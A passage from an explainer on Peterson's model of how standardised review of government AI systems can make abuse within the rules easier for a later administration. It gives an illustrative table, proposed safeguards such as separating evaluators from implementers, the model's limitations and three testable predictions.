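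The successor could also break the rules openly, and standardised checks make that harder. This table shows how the two dangers combine, using invented numbers (μ₀ = 0.05, η = 1 and x = 0.5).

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 26% | 41% |
| 1 | 15% | 42% | 51% |

The first round of standardisation makes the country safer because it prevents most open abuse. The next round prevents little more but makes the system much easier to learn, so the total danger rises again. Peterson shows that such a turning point exists if each further round prevents less open abuse than the last and the system is used widely enough.

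Governments may pass the turning point without meaning to. Staff can review only a limited number of doubtful cases. If they have time for 5% of the agency's cases, the AI can refer one in ten of its cases to them when it handles half the total, but only one in twenty when it handles them all. Wider use therefore pushes the agency towards stricter standardisation. A later democratic government may undo only part of this, because rebuilding the system is expensive and public services already depend on it.

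In Peterson's model, records that help outsiders detect abuse reduce the danger, while uniform and reusable approval criteria increase it. He therefore does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records. He recommends limiting how many versions of a decision officials can submit, separating the people who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse harmful decisions quickly.

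These safeguards suggest a useful test for AI policy in general, which is to ask, before building a system, what an unfriendly administration could do with it. Critics of the model reviews that officials discussed in 2026 also worried about political misuse. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because a company applying for approval does not control the reviewing agency.

The model is not based on data, and several of its assumptions are questionable. Clearer rules might shrink the grey area that a successor exploits, and Peterson accepts that this could weaken or remove the turning point. The main version treats each part of the administration as a separate opportunity for abuse. If agencies share the same software, a method of abuse that works in one may work in all of them, so the formula could underestimate the danger.

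He makes three predictions that researchers could check. First, after a change of government, disputed decisions that pass official checks should be more common where agencies use AI widely and review it by stable criteria. Second, this effect should be strongest where officials get quick feedback on their attempts and can act on it directly. Third, when a crisis leads an agency to expand its use of AI, later governments should reverse only part of the expansion. The most direct evidence would be internal records of officials rewording and resubmitting the same decision until it passed, but outsiders would rarely see those records.
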